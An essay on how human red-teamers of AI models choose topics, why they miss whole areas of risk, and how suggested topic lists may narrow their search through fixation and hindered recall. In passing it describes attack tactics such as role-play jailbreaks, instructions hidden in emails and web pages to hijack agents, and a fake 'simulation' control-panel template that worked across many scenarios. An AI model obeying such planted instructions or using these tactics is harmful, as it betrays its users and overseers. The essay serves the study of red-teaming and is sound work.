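# Anchoring and blind spots in human red-teaming of AI models

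## What human red-teaming is and what it means to cover a model's risks

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it behave harmfully or wrongly so that its developers can find and fix its faults. In human red-teaming, human testers type requests into a chatbot or other system, read the responses and report the failures. AI companies, universities and government bodies run these exercises.

Testers tend to probe the subjects they already have in mind, which can leave whole areas of a model's behaviour untested. Organisers therefore often hand out suggested topics, and language models now write some of them. These suggestions can introduce testers to subjects they would never have thought of, but can also draw them away from ones they would have thought of on their own.

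The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount that the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The American military kept these colours in its Cold War simulations, and computer security later borrowed the term for staged attacks on an organisation's own systems. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues pointed out that this definition leaves open, among other things, which flaws a team should look for and who should be on it.

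A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model, whereas red-teamers can adjust their approach based on what the model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a key advantage, but says that red-teaming may miss important classes of risk and that the team's make-up and instructions can affect which risks it covers.

### Who the testers are and what they do

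Some testers work for the company whose model they attack. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China, including in-house red-teamers, engineers who also test models, and people at outside firms that test for clients. Developers also recruit specialists in fields such as national security or healthcare. Some hire crowdworkers, who do short tasks online for a fee, or invite the public to take part. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe an online exercise from autumn 2024 that enrolled 457 people. It was open to any adult living in the United States and ran alongside a pilot by NIST, the US standards agency.

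Time limits and pay vary just as much. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 human-led exercises and found that time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and pay from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for experts.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole procedure of an early red-teaming exercise by the AI company Anthropic. Each crowdworker read instructions to "make the AI behave badly", with a few example topics, such as asking how to rob a bank, and an invitation to make up others. The worker wrote a short description of the planned attack, then started a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the system showed two possible replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Afterwards the worker rated their own success from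 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five such conversations, typically on five different topics. In total, 324 workers produced 38,961 attacks. Reviewers later read a sample of 1,000 and tagged each with up to two of 20 topics.

Red-teaming inside a company involves more preparation. One safety researcher told Ren and colleagues that he reads up on new threats, designs a test plan with coworkers and sets up the test environment before attacking the system. Afterwards he analyses the results, writes a report and sends the problems, with suggested improvements, to the departments concerned.

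### What to test and how to test it

Red-teaming involves deciding what to test and, separately, how to test it. The first decision is about subject, such as whether the model will help with fraud or give dangerous medical advice. The second is about wording and tactics. A tester interested in fraud might ask for help outright, ask the model to play a swindler in a story, or approach the subject gradually over several innocent-looking messages. Someone can be very good at all of these tactics and never think to test for dangerous medical advice.

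In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction and argued that research had largely ignored what to test. They compared model testing with ordinary software engineering, where ideally each test traces to a written requirement and every requirement has a test. Machine-learning projects often document their requirements poorly, so testers have no list to work through and rely on intuition and general knowledge.

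The way researchers compare attack methods adds to the neglect. To show that a new method beats an old one, they run both on the same harmful requests. Feffer and colleagues found in their 2026 review that nearly all work on automated attacks follows this pattern. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it doesn't show whether the requests were the right ones. Convenience probably plays a part too, because successes on a fixed list are easy to count and there is no complete list of things that could go wrong.

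Practitioners worry about the range of prompts they cover. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, and 20 of them saw the work as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. Four noted that covering more of this space achieves little if the prompts differ by only a few words.

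Testers also do not always choose what to test. An employee of a social media company told Ren and colleagues that his team of four divides up a list of keywords it receives, and that its discussions stay within those keywords. Whoever writes the list therefore largely decides what the team examines.

### Topics, coverage and blind spots

A topic is a subject area or kind of failure that a test probes, at a stated level of detail. In their 2026 experiments, Feffer and colleagues followed one branch of a published taxonomy of harms down three levels, from harm to autonomy, to loss of intellectual property, to getting a model to reproduce a long passage from a particular novel. A team that has asked for the passage has reached one topic, whichever level it uses. At the broadest level, the team could claim to have covered harms to autonomy, which would overstate what it tested.

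Coverage means which topics a set of tests reaches and how the tests are divided among them. Kennedy and colleagues describe the main aim of AI red-teaming as a comprehensive view of a model's "harm surface". No team can verify that it has achieved this. Anthropic's reviewers could choose from 20 topic labels and still often used "Other". In practice, researchers measure coverage against a list of topics, so the result depends on the quality of the list.

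A blind spot is a topic on which the model fails but which a tester or group of testers is very unlikely to probe. Ganguli and colleagues came close to documenting one. Their models had learned partly from Python code, yet the researchers observed no attacks in which crowdworkers asked for harmful programs. The topic was therefore untested, but calling it a blind spot would require knowing that the models would have written such programs. Anthropic's staff also exposed a gap in tactics, rather than topics, when they found successful attacks that were missing from the dataset, such as telling the model to play a malevolent character.

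The obvious remedy is to give testers suggestions. A suggested concept is a topic that a tool or organiser shows testers as worth probing, like the bank robbery in Anthropic's instructions. A seed concept is a starting idea for testing. In Yang and colleagues' tool, Weaver, the user types in a seed concept such as "online toxicity" and a language model generates related ones, such as "spreading misinformation".

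### Why a high success rate can hide poor coverage

The main figure reported in red-teaming is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs that draw the unwanted behaviour from the model. This rate has very little to do with coverage.

Suppose there are ten topics on which a model might fail. Anna writes 100 prompts, all meant to make the model insult people, and 80 of them work. Ben writes ten prompts on each of the ten topics. He gets eight insults, seven pieces of malicious code and five pieces of dangerous medical advice, and no failures on the other seven topics. Anna's success rate is 80% and Ben's is 20%, but Ben has tested all ten topics and found three kinds of failure, while Anna has tested one topic and found one.

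The reason is that the success rate is a weighted average. Write *w* for the share of prompts that go to a topic and *a* for the success rate within that topic. Then, summing over all topics:

attack success rate = Σ (*w* × *a*)

Anna gave nine topics a weight of zero, so her 80% would be the same whether the model was flawless on them or failed every time.

The example of Anna is also realistic. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote attacks with little thought by using a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter.

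Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that what it estimates depends on the mix of harmful requests and the criteria for success. Two rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are sound. Judging success is a weak point in these measurements. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of Anthropic's attacks, agreement among them and the original attacker on whether an attack succeeded had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

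### Embeddings and clusters

To count topics, someone has to group the tests by topic. People can do this by hand for a thousand conversations, but for forty thousand it is slow and expensive, so researchers often use embeddings.

An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a language model produces to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the numbers work like coordinates on a map with several hundred dimensions instead of two. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they have little in common. Yang and colleagues give the example of "rising sea level", which should be close to "sea surface temperature increase" and far from "waste management".

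A cluster is a group of texts or concepts whose embeddings lie close together. One way to find clusters is to start with every concept on its own and keep merging the nearest groups until those remaining are farther apart than some threshold. Researchers can then treat each cluster as a topic. A higher threshold yields fewer, broader topics. No threshold is correct in itself, and a claim that testers reached thirty topics means little without the threshold used.

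The choice of what to embed also matters. Ganguli and colleagues embedded whole conversations, reduced the embeddings to a two-dimensional map and labelled the clusters by hand. The clusters included 916 attempts to extract personal information and a small group of attacks about animal abuse. But a whole conversation contains tactics as well as subject matter, so two attacks on the same topic might land far apart because one of them is a role-play. Yang and colleagues embedded only the short names of the concepts that testers chose. This keeps tactics out, but it captures what testers meant to probe, which may differ from what their prompts probed.

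Tests can be varied without covering all of a model's risks. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns automated testing, caps the average cosine similarity between test scenarios in the same domain at 0.7. This guards against a set full of near-duplicates but cannot reveal a missing topic, since tests can differ greatly from one another and still include nothing on medical advice.

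### One tester's coverage and the group's

A group covers every topic that at least one of its members reaches, so its coverage can fall even when each member's coverage rises. Suppose four testers working without suggestions reach three topics each, with no overlap, for a total of twelve. If all four instead receive the same list of six suggested topics, and each covers five of them and nothing else, each tester's coverage rises from three topics to five, but the group's falls from twelve to at most six. Researchers who measured only the average tester's coverage would conclude that the list had helped.

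Adding testers does not necessarily widen the range of topics tested. About 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's dataset came from roughly 50 of the workers. Kennedy and colleagues favour public exercises partly because critics say in-house teams are not diverse enough and rely too much on the developer's own categories of harm. That seems right but incomplete. The 457 people in the exercise with NIST had only three scenarios to work on: getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel assistant to make mistakes, and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The format gave them little room to test anything else. A small team can also cover many topics by giving each person a different area to attack, as one engineer's team does in the study by Ren and colleagues.

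Suggesting topics to testers can add to the topics they cover or replace some topics with others. Ganguli and colleagues, whose tests lacked attacks on code, could have mentioned code in the instructions. They had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, however, and admitted that it was "unclear how to strike the right balance". Had they mentioned code, some workers might have tried it and otherwise carried on as before, which would have added a topic. Or the workers might have spent time on code instead of animal abuse. This would be displacement, in which one topic replaces another and the total may not change. Since a session has a fixed length, some displacement is likely whenever testers follow a suggestion. The harm depends on whether anyone else in the group would have covered the topics that dropped out.

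## Why testers left to themselves miss whole topics

When nobody steers a group of testers, the topics they cover depend on what each member chooses to try. Anthropic's crowdworkers had little guidance in 2022. Their instructions were loose, and they chose their own subjects. The models they attacked are long obsolete, but the record of their choices is still useful.

Ganguli and colleagues had a sample of the attacks labelled by topic. The five most common labels were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying and harassment. Child abuse, self-harm, terrorism and animal abuse were among the rarer ones. A low count doesn't prove that workers overlooked a topic, because the organisers encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. Some may well have thought of child abuse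 and chosen to avoid it.

The 50 or so workers who produced 80% of the attacks were only about 15% of the group, so their habits largely determined what the dataset contains. Effort was even more concentrated in a recent competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agents read. The 50 most active made about 88% of the 272,000 attempts, an average of roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the others.

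However, the organisers of that competition wrote all 41 scenarios, so its results can't be used to tell which topics people would have chosen. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) has the same limitation. It reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people to produce behaviours that the organisers had specified. Both exercises were much larger than Anthropic's, but they provide much more evidence about tactics than about the choice of topic.

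### Testers start from what they have met

Testers have blind spots partly because people think first of things they have already seen. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. One of them found it harder to decide what to try than how to try it, and said he was "full of ideas" as soon as someone gave him a goal.

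Many interviewees took inspiration from each other. One described a core of perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who adopted and reworked one another's ideas. Inie and colleagues recorded goals such as getting a model to explain how to cook methamphetamine, evade taxes or raise the dead. Most interviewees had no organised record of what they had tried, which must have made it hard to notice what they had left out.

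Professional researchers borrow topics too. Ten of the 22 practitioners in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reused existing datasets, and they often adopted the datasets' categories of harm. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it. Another drew most of his prompts from illegal activities, which he considered the most important and "most straightforward" harms. A third noticed that a dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions consisted largely of rewordings, but such complaints seldom led anyone to question the categories themselves. If a popular dataset omits a topic, several later projects may therefore omit it too.

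These interviews are good evidence of where testers get their ideas, but they don't measure how many topics testers miss as a result. To measure that, researchers have to compare the topics testers try with a wider range of topics on which the model fails, as Yang and colleagues did in their experiment with Weaver.

### The pull of the last success

Once testers find a failure, they tend to look for more nearby, which is called local search. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are stereotyped as less able. Each had 45 minutes to make a chatbot express this stereotype. Most struggled at first, then improved markedly after their first success and kept using whatever had worked.

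One participant used role-play in five of her eight attacks. She asked the model to play a friend giving advice about a blind date, then the organiser of a student programme, then a senior manager awaiting a new recruit. Across the group, role-play was the most common approach and worked about 70% of the time. Two less common approaches worked every time, though they were tried only a small number of times. No tester could have known this from a handful of attempts.

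These testers mainly reused a tactic, since the study had fixed the topic. The participant who kept returning to role-play also moved from dating to student life to the workplace, so she widened her coverage within that topic. The study is therefore strong evidence that people repeat what works, but only indirect evidence that they neglect other topics.

It is often sensible for testers to keep searching near their first success. Similar failures may have a common cause, and developers may need several examples to understand it. Staying close to a successful attack can also win competitions. In one run by Dziemian and colleagues, a single user submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. This template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But when many testers have their first success in the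 same place and all stay there, other topics go untested, even though each tester is behaving reasonably.

### What pay and time limits reward

In their 2024 review of six red-teaming exercises, Feffer and colleagues concluded that crowdsourced testers with little time concentrated on risks where failures were easy to find, and that harder ones "may remain completely untested". Subject experts, who were usually less pressed for time, chose different risks and explored them in more detail. This is a plausible reading of published accounts, but the review did not measure how much time pressure contributed, and the experts also differed from the crowdworkers in knowledge and in how organisers had selected them.

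Under Anthropic's payment scheme, most workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and could finish at least two sets an hour. Because they were paid by the set, a worker who sped up by filling in a template would have earned more per hour than one who stopped to think of an unfamiliar topic.

This scheme rewarded attacks that were quick to write, whether or not they succeeded. Consistent with that incentive, offensive language was among the most common subjects, even though attempts to elicit it seemed to succeed less often than requests for advice on committing violence. If workers had simply chosen the attacks most likely to succeed, they would presumably have moved away from offensive language. Testers may favor attacks that are easy to think of, easy to write or easy to pull off, and each preference would leave different topics untested.

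The 2026 competition also provides some evidence against the idea that testers prefer weak targets. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on the most robust model to 8.5% on the least robust, and participants could switch between models freely. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, and the weaker ones did not systematically attract more. This evidence is limited, though, because the organisers had hidden the models' names and because choosing a model differs from choosing a topic.

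More time might help, although nobody seems to have tested how much. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 14 of the 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed that they couldn't keep exploring. But a longer session adds topics only if testers use the extra time to try new ones.

### Shared gaps

Testers with similar backgrounds are less likely to cover each other's gaps. Of the 115 Anthropic crowdworkers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and 106 reported no disability. None gave an age under 25. *STAR* (2024), which describes a project that assigned topics to its testers, notes a similar skew in other exercises and adds that most red-teaming uses English.

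Testers' similar training may matter as much. Majumdar and colleagues report that most red-teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of linguistic, historical, legal or ethical subjects. All 22 practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had a computer science background, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside the field. Nineteen of them tested only single questions and answers, so they would all have missed a failure that appears several messages into a conversation. Working closely with developers can also narrow what testers look for. A researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how a model was trained look for faults where its training suggests they will find them, and become less creative.

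One practitioner gave Alvarado Garcia and colleagues an example of what a uniform group could miss. He had asked a model in English and Chinese whether prolonged phone use would affect his eyesight. The English answer was a sarcastic suggestion that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese answer was not to worry and to carry on using his phone. These failures are quite different, and a group that tests only in English would see only the first.

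Such cases make it likely that similar people share blind spots, but there is little evidence of how much this narrows coverage. Anthropic, for example, collected its data anonymously, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether workers' backgrounds affected their attacks.

### Why adding similar testers helps little

When every tester is unlikely to try the same topic, the whole group can miss it. If 20 testers work independently and each has a 5% chance of trying a certain topic, the chance that all 20 miss it is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

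Now suppose that the testers all come from one source, such as a single company or crowdworking site. There are two equally likely possibilities. Either the topic is foreign to everyone from that source, and each tester has no chance of trying it, or it is somewhat familiar and each has a 10% chance. The average is still 5%. But the chance that the whole group misses the topic is now

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.90^20 ≈ 0.56

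The risk that the group misses the topic has risen from 36% to 56%, although the average tester is no less likely to try it. Nobody tries the topic in the bad case, and the higher individual chance in the good case helps only a little, because the group needs only one tester to try the topic and several may do so.

Recruiting more people from the same source hardly reduces the risk:

| Number of testers | Chance that all miss the topic, if each independently has a 5% chance | Chance that all miss it, if they share a source |
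|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 56% |
| 40 | 13% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 50% |

When testers share a source, the risk of missing the topic can never fall below 50%, because half of all such groups have no chance of covering it, however large they are. The result changes little if that chance is slightly above zero. If each tester had a 0.1% chance of covering the topic in the bad case and a 9.9% chance in the good one, a group of 100 would still miss it about 45% of the time.

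Recruiting testers from more sources reduces the risk of missing a topic more than adding testers from the same source. Suppose the original 20 testers came from two unrelated sources, ten from each, and each source had a separate 50% chance that all its testers were blind to the topic. The risk of missing it would fall from 56% to about 45%. With five testers from each of four such sources, it would fall to about 40%, which is lower than 100 testers from one source could achieve.

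The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these probabilities for a real group. Real sources also overlap, since people in different companies read the same papers and news. But the example shows that to predict whether a group will miss a topic, an organiser needs to know both the average tester's chance of trying it and whether the testers are likely to miss it together.

### Organisations rarely ask users

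Testers could learn about unfamiliar harms from the people who use a system, but few of the practitioners Ren and colleagues interviewed drew on user research to decide what to look for. One tried to imagine the user's perspective himself. When the researchers asked whom the testing was meant to protect, the practitioners gave vague and varied answers, including teenagers, people who are easily misled, and the customers of an online shop.

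One company brought users into its red team but chose particularly aggressive ones to act as attackers. This may uncover more kinds of deliberate misuse, but it is less likely to reveal what happens to someone who trusts the system and uses it as intended.

Subject experts are not a full substitute either. An engineer working on a therapy chatbot said that psychologists had helped design and test it. The questionnaires they knew from clinical work were sound, but users often found them confusing or unsatisfying when they came from an AI, so the team shortened them.

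Late testing makes this worse. Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem can require expensive rework, so managers have a reason to discourage certain questions. One team found it could break into a weather prediction system and pause its sensors. The team's leaders eventually ordered it to stop the attacks.

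Rules can also narrow the search. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether the model would reproduce them. Despite its length, the list covers only one kind of failure.

These accounts come from 17 people in China, and other countries may differ. They show that some organisations leave users out, but not how many harms those organisations missed as a result.

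### What open-ended testing finds

Intuition and personal experience also lead testers to failures that no list contains. In *DisaBench* (2026), red-teamers found harms to people with disabilities that existing taxonomies did not cover, then worked with people with disabilities to define new categories. Some of the harms took specific knowledge to recognise, such as a model giving worse answers once a user mentions a disability. Each answer might look acceptable on its own, so a tester would compare them only if they already suspected the problem.

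A private tutor in the study by Kim and colleagues had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor wondered whether people really talked that way, and had the model play a parent gossiping to a friend after interviewing a tutor from a regional university. An organiser might have listed educational prejudice as a topic, but would probably not have thought of this scene. But the researchers had already chosen the topic, so the example is better evidence that experience adds depth within a topic than that it helps testers discover new ones.

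A list of categories can also miss topics. Ganguli and colleagues took the frequent use of the label "Other" as a sign that no fixed set of labels was likely to be complete. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two projects. One practitioner defined 22 categories before testing began, which kept the work focused but could lead testers to overlook unexpected harms. Another collected people's real attempts to manipulate a chatbot and then sorted them into six types. This approach can capture attempts that nobody anticipated, but the result depends more on the sorter's judgement.

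This is a good reason to keep some testing open-ended, but not to rely on it alone. Papers can only report the failures that testers' intuition found, so they make intuition look more reliable than it is. The tutor's experience led to a new scenario, but the same kind of experience leads other testers back to familiar ones. Experience widens a group's coverage only if its members have had different experiences. Ganguli and colleagues thought that a combination might be worthwhile, with some testers working from a taxonomy and others free to find what it leaves out.

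Drawing on painful experience can also harm the testers. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues reported more distress after the session than before it, and a lower opinion of their own group. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support, even though they had screened out applicants who seemed especially vulnerable.

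## Anchoring, fixation and framing as ways a suggestion can narrow a search

When a list of suggested topics narrows what testers try, people usually call this anchoring, a term psychologists first used for something else. Several other effects could cause the narrowing, and they lead to different predictions.

Suppose a tester called Clara has an hour to attack a chatbot. On her own, she would try fraud, insults, dangerous medical advice and bad legal advice to tenants. Instead, the organiser gives her a list of ten suggested topics. Five are kinds of fraud, and the other five are kinds of malicious code, which she would not have thought of.

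### Anchoring concerns numbers

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used "anchoring" to describe how different starting values lead people to different estimates, each biased towards its starting value. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce an arbitrary number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

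People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw the numbers in descending order, starting with 8 × 7, and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

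Anchoring in this sense would affect Clara's estimates of quantities. After seeing ten topics, she might guess that about ten are worth testing. If the organiser mentioned that 5% of prompts had succeeded so far, her estimate of the failure rate would probably stay near 5%. But we can't predict from this effect whether she will think of tenants.

The same paper describes another effect that may matter more to Clara. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which Tversky and Kahneman called availability. Someone planning an expedition may badly underestimate the danger because some possible disasters never come to mind. Similarly, a list of ten vivid topics might lead Clara to overrate those risks and to feel finished once she has tried them all.

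### Fixation on an example

Jansson and Smith (1991) introduced the term "design fixation" for a "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what designers come up with. They gave student designers problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a spill-proof coffee cup. Some students also saw a picture of an existing solution, while the others had only the written problem.

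*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) summarises these experiments. Students who had seen an example produced about as many designs as students who hadn't, but their designs resembled the example more closely. In a later experiment in the series, the group that had seen an example was also less flexible and less original. Designers sometimes copy a feature of an example even when it doesn't suit the task.

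Researchers often measure fixation as the share of the example's features that reappear in a new design. If an example has 14 features and a sketch repeats seven of them, the score is 0.5. Overlap alone does not prove fixation, because designers often draw common features anyway. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* discusses whether the resemblance comes from unconscious conformity or from sampling probability. A control group is important for telling these apart. Clara would face the same ambiguity if she tested fraud after seeing it on the list, because she might have tested it anyway.

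Fixation would lead Clara to borrow features from the ten topics even after she had moved on from them. She might invent a sixth kind of fraud, or another crime committed for money. She could write as many prompts as usual and feel inventive while finding fewer kinds of failure.

### Seeing part of a list can hinder recall of the rest

Slamecka (1968) reported that showing people some of the words they are trying to remember makes it harder for them to recall the others. Psychologists call this part-list cuing impairment. In the usual experiment, everyone studies a list of words. One group then tries to recall it unaided, while the other first sees some of the words as hints. To keep the comparison fair, researchers count only the words that were not given as hints. In the first of Slamecka's six experiments, people who saw half of the list as hints recalled fewer of the remaining words.

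*Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined 109 samples totalling 5,605 participants. In experiments that compared separate groups, people given hints scored on average 0.55 standard deviations lower than people without them. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with hints did worse than about 71% of people without them. When the same people tried both conditions, the difference was 0.45 standard deviations.

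Psychologists disagree about the cause. Hints may disrupt the order in which people would otherwise have recalled the words. They may instead strengthen people's memory of the hinted words, which then interfere with recall of the others. Or people may suppress the other words while going over the hints. If hints only disrupt the order, recall should recover once they are removed. It does in some experiments but not in others, so there is probably more than one cause. If the same holds for Clara, putting the list away might or might not bring her own ideas back.

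An experiment by Roediger (1978), described in Bäuml's *Retrieval Inhibition in Episodic Recall*, is closer to Clara's situation. Participants learned words from several categories and later received the names of half the categories. They then recalled more words from the named categories and fewer from the others. Clara's list names fraud and malicious code, so she will probably think of more kinds of fraud than usual and be less likely to think of tenants.

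Hindered recall can only make her miss topics she already knew, so it can't affect malicious code, which she would never have thought of. The list could therefore remove one of her blind spots while suppressing one of her own ideas. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, proposes something similar about AI assistance in general: it may widen the range of ideas a person can reach and push out the person's own within the same session. The paper is theoretical, and Ru offers this as an idea to test.

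### Framing and over-reliance

The way options are framed changes which one people choose, even when the outcomes are the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the certain option. When another group read the same outcomes described as deaths, most chose the gamble.

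Testers could face a similar choice. Suppose Clara can stay with a familiar topic and be sure of finding two failures, or try an unfamiliar one with a one-in-three chance of finding six. She would probably lean towards the familiar topic if the organiser talks about failures found, and be more willing to gamble if the organiser talks about failures missed. The names of the ten topics would be the same either way. In their 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues use "framing" more broadly, to mean the influence of red-teaming instructions on what testers attempt.

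Over-reliance means trusting a machine more than its performance justifies. Clara would be over-relying on the AI model that wrote her list if she assumed the list was complete and stopped at the tenth topic. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) examined over-reliance alongside anchoring and framing in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*. They asked 400 people to search for the highest point in an invisible landscape by turning two dials with 24 settings each, which gave 576 combinations. Each person did two searches alone and two with an AI helper that controlled one of the dials. Half saw their scores as gains and half as losses. Separately, the researchers told half of the participants the best score available.

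The anchor (the known best score) and the framing both affected how people worked with the helper. Some participants, particularly those who saw losses, trusted the helper too much and got worse results. The experiment shows that anchoring, fixation and framing can all operate in one search. But the anchor was an accurate number that could help people decide when to stop, which is quite different from a list of places to look.

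A warning that the list is incomplete might correct Clara's over-reliance. It would help less with hindered recall, because she could distrust the list completely and still struggle to think of subjects that aren't on it. Writing every prompt by hand wouldn't protect her either, because she could still take every subject from the list. Ru makes this distinction between who carries out a step and who decides what the steps should be.

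### Why fixation and hindered recall fit better

Numerical anchoring is a poor model for a list of topics. Participants in the wheel experiment each gave one answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and the evidence of bias was that their answers lay too close to the starting number. Clara gives many answers, and topics such as fraud and tenants' rights don't lie on a scale. It is also hard to see what "adjusting" would mean for her, since she does not start at fraud and move gradually towards a correct topic.

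"Anchoring" is still a reasonable name for testers staying closer to the suggestions than they would have without them, which researchers can measure by representing topics as embeddings. But the name leaves out why testers stay close, and the reason affects what an organiser should do. More varied examples might help if Clara is copying features of the examples, but if she can't recall her own ideas, she needs a way to recover them.

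Fixation and hindered recall also affect the topics she adds herself differently. Fixation should make those topics resemble the list, while hindered recall should make her miss familiar topics, and the ones she adds instead need not resemble the list. A study that only counted how many unlisted topics people tried could not distinguish the two effects.

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, use both ideas to explain how AI suggestions can narrow human thinking. Language models tend to offer typical ideas, and reading these makes it harder for people to retrieve alternatives they could otherwise have produced. The review also reports an experiment in which prompting people to make their ideas more distinct had essentially no effect on how diverse the ideas were, although the same technique worked well on language models. If that holds for testers,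 inviting them to go beyond the list may achieve little.

A serious weakness in the case for hindered recall is that nearly all the evidence comes from people who studied a list shortly before the test, whereas testers draw on knowledge gathered over years. Experiments with general knowledge have given mixed results. As Pepe and colleagues recount, one study found that hints hurt recall of celebrity names but not of US states, and another found that they did hurt recall of states. A third, which used subjects from planets to Pixar films, found that hints helped with some and hurt with others. Longer delays between study and test also weaken the impairment, and after half an hour or more the hints sometimes help. Hindered recall is therefore a plausible explanation of what happens to testers, but the experiments closest to their situation have given the least consistent results.

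### What happens when people generate ideas with AI

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested fixation directly by giving 60 people 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as possible for a chatbot's avatar. Everyone saw an example avatar with 14 notable features. A third worked unaided, a third could use Google's image search and a third could use Midjourney, an AI image generator.

People repeated more of the example's features when they had access to images. The study's statistical model implies that a typical sketch repeated roughly 24% of those features when people worked unaided, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. The difference between the two tools is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that looking at pictures can increase fixation, but only weak evidence that AI pictures increase it more than other pictures do.

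Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, overstate the study's results when they say that the designs made with AI were less varied than those made with image search. Compared with people who worked unaided, Midjourney users produced about 19% fewer sketches and image searchers about 39% fewer. Variety, which the researchers measured by sorting all 277 sketches into 83 clusters, also fell further with image search. For Midjourney, the data are compatible with no effect on either measure. AI looked slightly worse for variety only after the researchers adjusted for the number of sketches, and they called that evidence anecdotal.

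The researchers also noticed from the sketches and interviews that some people's fixation moved from the original example to the AI's images, which they call "fixation displacement". The fixation score could not have detected this because it counted only features of the original example. The observation is still relevant to testers, since a tool that frees people from one set of familiar ideas could tie them to another.

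Text produces similar results in at least one case. *Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Bordas and colleagues in which people used ChatGPT to think of ways to protect an egg dropped from ten metres. They came up with more ideas but remained fixated on particular kinds of solution.

In an experiment summarised by Al-Refai and colleagues, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that stories people wrote with AI were individually more creative but more alike. Similarly, a shared list of topics can widen each tester's coverage while narrowing the group's.

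Testers' ideas can converge without fixation. De Freitas and colleagues point out that separate sessions with a language model draw on the same training, so they produce similar ideas even when the prompts look different. Ten testers might each use the model's suggestions sensibly, without losing any of their own ideas, and still end up with similar ideas because the model gave them overlapping lists.

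*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimated that working with AI reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.863 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual convention. The estimate was based on only six comparisons, with 1,017 participants in total, and fell to 0.656 without one outlier. Removing any single study still left a reduction, so the direction seems fairly secure, but the size of the effect varied between studies and depended partly on who took part.

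Six comparisons also cannot represent all the ways people use AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. These studies show that AI can reduce a group's diversity, but they provide much less evidence of how often it does.
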